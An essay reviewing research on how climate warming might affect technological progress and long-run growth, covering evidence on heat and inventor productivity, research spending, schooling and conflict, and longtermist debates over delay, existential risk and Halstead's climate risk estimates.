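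Tol uses growth theory to argue that warming has no lasting effect on growth, even in models where productivity depends on economic decisions. He concludes that Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's projections conflict with that theory. This is a good argument about lost output, but it doesn't cover the possibility that warming makes research less productive, which would slow growth permanently if β were zero.

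### The frontier effect in Nath and colleagues' projection

Nath and colleagues are among the few who estimate how much warming harms frontier technology. They assume that each country's contribution to world technology falls by the same percentage as its income, and they weight countries by their patents. With 3.7°C of warming, frontier technology in 2099 is then 8.8% below its baseline in one version of their estimates and 4.3% below in the other.

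Only part of that shortfall reaches incomes by 2099, because countries build mostly on their own past techniques. In the first version, the frontier has a weight of 0.08 in what each country builds on, and in the second, 0.21:

- 8.8% × 0.08 = 0.7 points, which raises the world loss from 11.5% to 12.2%
- 4.3% × 0.21 = 0.9 points, which raises it from 6.8% to 7.7%

Warming permanently cuts the frontier's annual growth rate by 0.09 or 0.04 percentage points. The cut is tiny next to a growth rate of 2%, but over 500 years it would lower income by 36% or 18%, more than all the other damage in the projection.

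Nath and colleagues are cautious about this result because direct evidence is lacking, and their estimates by sector give another reason for doubt. A 1°C shock in a hot country lowered farm output by about 4% but had no detectable effect on the rest of the economy, where most research happens. The margins of error leave room for moderate harm outside farming, but a fall in national income may still be a poor guide to a fall in research.

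The other reason is that their equation for the frontier assumes each year's technology builds fully on the last (a β of zero), which makes the effect on growth permanent. With a β of 3, the income loss from the same damage to research would level off at about 3% or 1.4%, and growth would recover.

### Does heat make inventors less productive?

The most detailed evidence comes from Drouven's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Environmental Dynamics and Interactions with Innovation*. In one chapter, Drouven, Eugenie Dugoua and Sefi Roth followed about 182,000 prolific US inventors from 2000 to 2020. They counted the days each inventor's home city spent in each temperature band over three years, then compared the same inventor's patent applications after warmer and cooler periods.

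One extra day with a high above 20°C, instead of 10 to 15°C, lowered patent applications by 0.12%. Hotter days reduced applications no more than warm ones did, which seems to differ from the pattern for outdoor workers. Very cold days raised applications. Inventors may work less when the weather is pleasant, an explanation Drouven suggests alongside poor sleep and slower thinking.

With 180 extra warm days over three years, an average inventor in the sample would lose one application. But lasting warming adds warm days every year. These inventors' cities have about 62 days a year with highs between 15 and 20°C. One degree of warming would push roughly a fifth of those days above 20°C, adding 37 warm days over three years and reducing applications by about 4%. If every home had air conditioning, Drouven's estimate would fall to 0.05% per warm day, and the loss to just under 2%. With a β of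 3, a lasting 2 to 4% fall in research worldwide would eventually lower income by 0.6 to 1.5%.

Even that may be too high. When Drouven removed California, home to a quarter of the inventors, warm days no longer had any effect. The scarcity of air conditioning in California is a plausible reason, since only about a third of homes in its dense coastal counties have it, compared with 84% nationally. But the effect could also come from something peculiar to the state's technology industry.

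Research spending also seems to grow more slowly in warm years. In *Global Temperature, R&D Expenditure, and Growth*, Donadelli, Grüning and colleagues (2017) found that a rise in global temperature lowered the growth of business research spending in the G7, a group of large rich economies, by 0.6 to 0.84 percentage points. When they used each country's own temperature instead, the estimated effect was about half as large and not clearly different from zero.

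They read the gap as a sign that global temperature is the better measure of climate change. The same gap would appear if research spending slowed for other reasons while the planet warmed. Their data cover 1981 to 2015, so they have only 35 values of global temperature, even fewer than Bilal and Känzig have. They control for the financial crisis, but not for the many other things that changed over those decades.

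Earlier research on scientific output also found an effect of heat on innovation but not its cause, the economist Benjamin Jones told SciDev.Net, according to Davis. Jones also worked on the Dell study of hot years. Li finds that inventors are more likely to leave firms exposed to climate shocks, and that those firms' later patents are less valuable. These losses to firms may not reduce innovation worldwide, because the inventors take their skills elsewhere.

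### Research that warming encourages

Heat and floods also give inventors new problems to solve. In another chapter, Drouven finds that one more flood in a US county raises its residents' flood-related patent applications by 9.4% the next year. Long and Wang (2026) report in *From Heat to High-Tech* that rising temperatures in China led to more patents both for coping with heat and for cutting emissions.

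Whether these useful inventions add to the world's total progress depends on what their inventors would have done otherwise. A breeder who spends ten years developing heat-tolerant maize may only keep yields where they were. The shifts in research that Moscona and Sastry found in US farming, and that Dietz and Lanz model for the whole economy, would mean more climate patents and slower growth elsewhere.

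### Money that goes to repair

A poorer world could also do less research because it has less to spend. How much this matters depends on what research needs. In Jones's model it needs people, and a 10% loss of income doesn't reduce their number. Researchers' pay falls along with everyone else's, but just as many people keep doing research.

Laboratories and equipment cost money too. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), new knowledge comes from research spending as well as research workers, and a lasting change in either alters the level of output but not its long-run growth. To get an upper limit, suppose research depended only on spending, and spending stayed a fixed share of output. With γ at one-third, a loss of 10% would reduce research, which would reduce income, which would reduce research again, until the total loss reached

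1 − 0.9^1.5 = 14.6%

The 2.7% loss in DICE for 2.8°C of warming would become 4%. Governments could prevent this increase by protecting research budgets, which are a small share of output. But research is easier to cut than flood repairs, so they could also make the loss larger.

### Schooling, health and future researchers

Many of the next century's researchers could grow up in hot countries. Drouven cites evidence that pupils score lower on tests taken on hot days.

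By Jones's figures, a year of schooling raises a worker's productivity by about 5 to 7%. If a hotter climate reduced every child's learning by the equivalent of half a year of school, a large assumption, output per worker would be about 3% lower once the affected children made up the whole workforce. That would take 40 years or more, and the loss would then stop growing.

The loss to the frontier would be smaller. If a third of the world's potential researchers came from hot, poor countries and warming kept a tenth of them from becoming researchers, research effort would fall by 3.3% and income would eventually be 1.1% lower everywhere. Both fractions are guesses, and there seems to be no study that measures them directly. Slower income growth in those countries would have a similar effect, by delaying the universities and companies that would employ researchers.

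Deaths also matter to the theory, because fewer people produce fewer ideas. In Carleton and colleagues' high-emissions projection, warming causes 73 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people by 2100, after adaptation. If those deaths were spread evenly over all ages, they would cut population growth by 0.073 percentage points and long-run economic growth by a third of that, or 0.024 points. Heat mostly kills old people, who have finished having children and have usually stopped working, so the true effect must be much smaller.

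### Conflict and institutions

Ideas raise incomes only where people can put them to use. Jones points out that productivity in Italy and Spain fell for two decades, though neither country lost any knowledge. The decline probably happened because capital and workers ended up in less productive firms.

War and bad government do the same on a larger scale. Dell, Jones and Olken found that poor countries face a higher risk of coups and similar upheavals in hot years. If that extra risk lasted, a poor country that was one degree hotter for a century would have about four more upheavals, on top of the four or five it would have had anyway. The country could fail to catch up for generations. But Dell, Jones and Olken found no effect on armed conflict, and hot countries may adapt to the heat politically, as they do in other ways.

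Losing contact with the outside world would be worse for a country's long-run income than a coup. If isolation halved the weight on the frontier in Nath and colleagues' model from 0.08 to 0.04, a lasting 1% fall in how well a country adopts technology would eventually lower its income by 22% instead of 12%. No one has yet shown that gradual warming isolates countries in this way.

The countries most at risk import most of their technology, so their troubles would have little effect on the technological frontier in the short run. Conflict between the countries that do most of the world's research would affect it more, but there is even less evidence about that risk.

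Of these routes, only the effects of heat on inventors and on research spending have direct estimates, and both estimates are fragile. Most of the rough figures above are between 1 and 5% of income. They would add to the published damage totals, sometimes by as much as the DICE estimate itself, but they are far too small to stop progress.

### Delay and permanent loss

Some philosophers judge events by their effect on the whole future, over thousands or millions of years. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is the best-known statement of this view, called longtermism. On that scale, a permanent loss matters far more than a delay.

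In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom distinguished delaying progress from losing the whole future. If humanity could one day settle other star systems, every century of delay forgoes about 10^38 lives by his estimate. But a century is a negligible part of a future that could last billions of years. He calculated that cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

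Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis (2013) extended the argument beyond extinction to "trajectory changes", which make the world slightly better or worse at every later time. A level loss from warming is not obviously a trajectory change. If technology has a ceiling, a world that grows more slowly reaches the same ceiling later. Income takes 233 years to reach 100 times its present level at 2% annual growth and 245 years at 1.9%. If that level were the ceiling, even this permanent cut in growth would delay reaching it by 12 years.

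On this reasoning, the growth estimates matter less than small chances of catastrophe. Bilal and Känzig's central figure is a delay of 38 years, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a future of a billion years is an expected loss of 10,000 years. The comparison only works for someone who gives people 100 million years from now the same weight as people today, and who trusts a probability that small.

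Slow growth could still matter to a longtermist if it left humanity in danger for longer. MacAskill worries that a stagnant world would be stuck with technologies that can destroy it, without developing those that would protect it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next century, or 0.18% a year. If a 10% loss of income extended the dangerous period by 5.3 years, it would add nearly one percentage point of risk, far more than most estimates of the direct danger from climate change.

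That calculation assumes that risk builds up over time at a rate that doesn't depend on economic growth. But much of Ord's total risk estimate comes from technologies that haven't been invented yet, and slower growth delays those too. It is unclear whether a poorer world is more or less dangerous on balance.

### Halstead's reading of the damage estimates

John Halstead wrote the longest study of climate change from this point of view, *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), as research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead considers whether climate change could lead to extinction, permanent collapse, a lasting worsening of human values, or prolonged economic stagnation.

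On stagnation, Halstead relies mainly on studies that add up damage sector by sector, which put the loss at around 5% of world output at 4°C. Regressions on national output put it at about 25%, but Halstead thinks they rest on doubtful statistical assumptions. Either way, average income in 2100 would be several times today's. Halstead finished the report before Bilal and Känzig published their estimates, but even their 53% loss would leave average income about twice its present level.

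Halstead acknowledges that the sector studies leave out tipping points and any effect on technological progress, but thinks neither is likely to outweigh the growth in living standards. The evidence on research supports that judgement for world averages. It is less reassuring for poor countries, where Halstead accepts that a significant fraction of people could end up worse off than they are today.

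Halstead's report puts the risk of extinction from the direct effects of warming at no more than about 1 in 100,000. The indirect risk, mainly through war between great powers, is of the same order, and Halstead could not construct a plausible case for more than 1 in 1,000. Ord's estimate for climate change as a whole is 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Halstead concludes that an extra dollar or hour of work would do more good against engineered pandemics, nuclear war or dangerous artificial intelligence, because climate change already attracts about a trillion dollars a year and far fewer people work on these other risks.

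### Climate change as a cause of other dangers

Critics of this reading mostly accept that warming is unlikely to end civilization by itself, but they object that it makes other disasters more likely. Ord calls something like this a risk factor, a condition that raises existential risk without being an existential catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the standard example.

The estimates are very sensitive to this possibility. If warming raised Ord's total risk by a hundredth, from 16.7% to 16.8%, the increase would be about 1 in 600. That is more than 160 times Halstead's best estimate, yet too small to detect in any historical record.

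Halstead argues against a large effect by looking at the causes of war. Researchers agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil war than poverty and weak states. Warming could plausibly strain relations between India and Pakistan by damaging farming, but it seems unlikely to cause a war between the United States and China or Russia.

Some critics think this reasoning is too simple because it follows one cause at a time. A heatwave might ruin several harvests and lead countries to ban grain exports. Governments might then fall, leaving a crisis elsewhere unmanaged. These critics add that the climate played a part in many past collapses, and that a tightly connected world economy may be more fragile than it looks.

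Halstead has replied that those collapses were local, that most followed cooling rather than warming, and that they struck societies in which nearly everyone farmed. Deaths from weather disasters have fallen steeply over the past century. If heat and failed harvests could set off a worldwide cascade, the poorer world of the 1920s should have been more vulnerable to one than ours is. The critics answer that a world economy this connected is only a few decades old. If the chance of a cascade were 5% a century, we would not expect to have seen one yet.

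Past data can't settle this argument, so it depends on which side bears the burden of proof. Critics say Halstead demands a worked-out chain of events for climate change while accepting speculative forecasts for artificial intelligence and engineered viruses. Halstead thinks the chain is much easier to describe for a virus. Halstead also argues that all large dangers have indirect effects, and that dangers with larger direct effects probably have larger indirect effects too. If so, counting indirect effects would raise the estimate for climate change without changing its rank among them.
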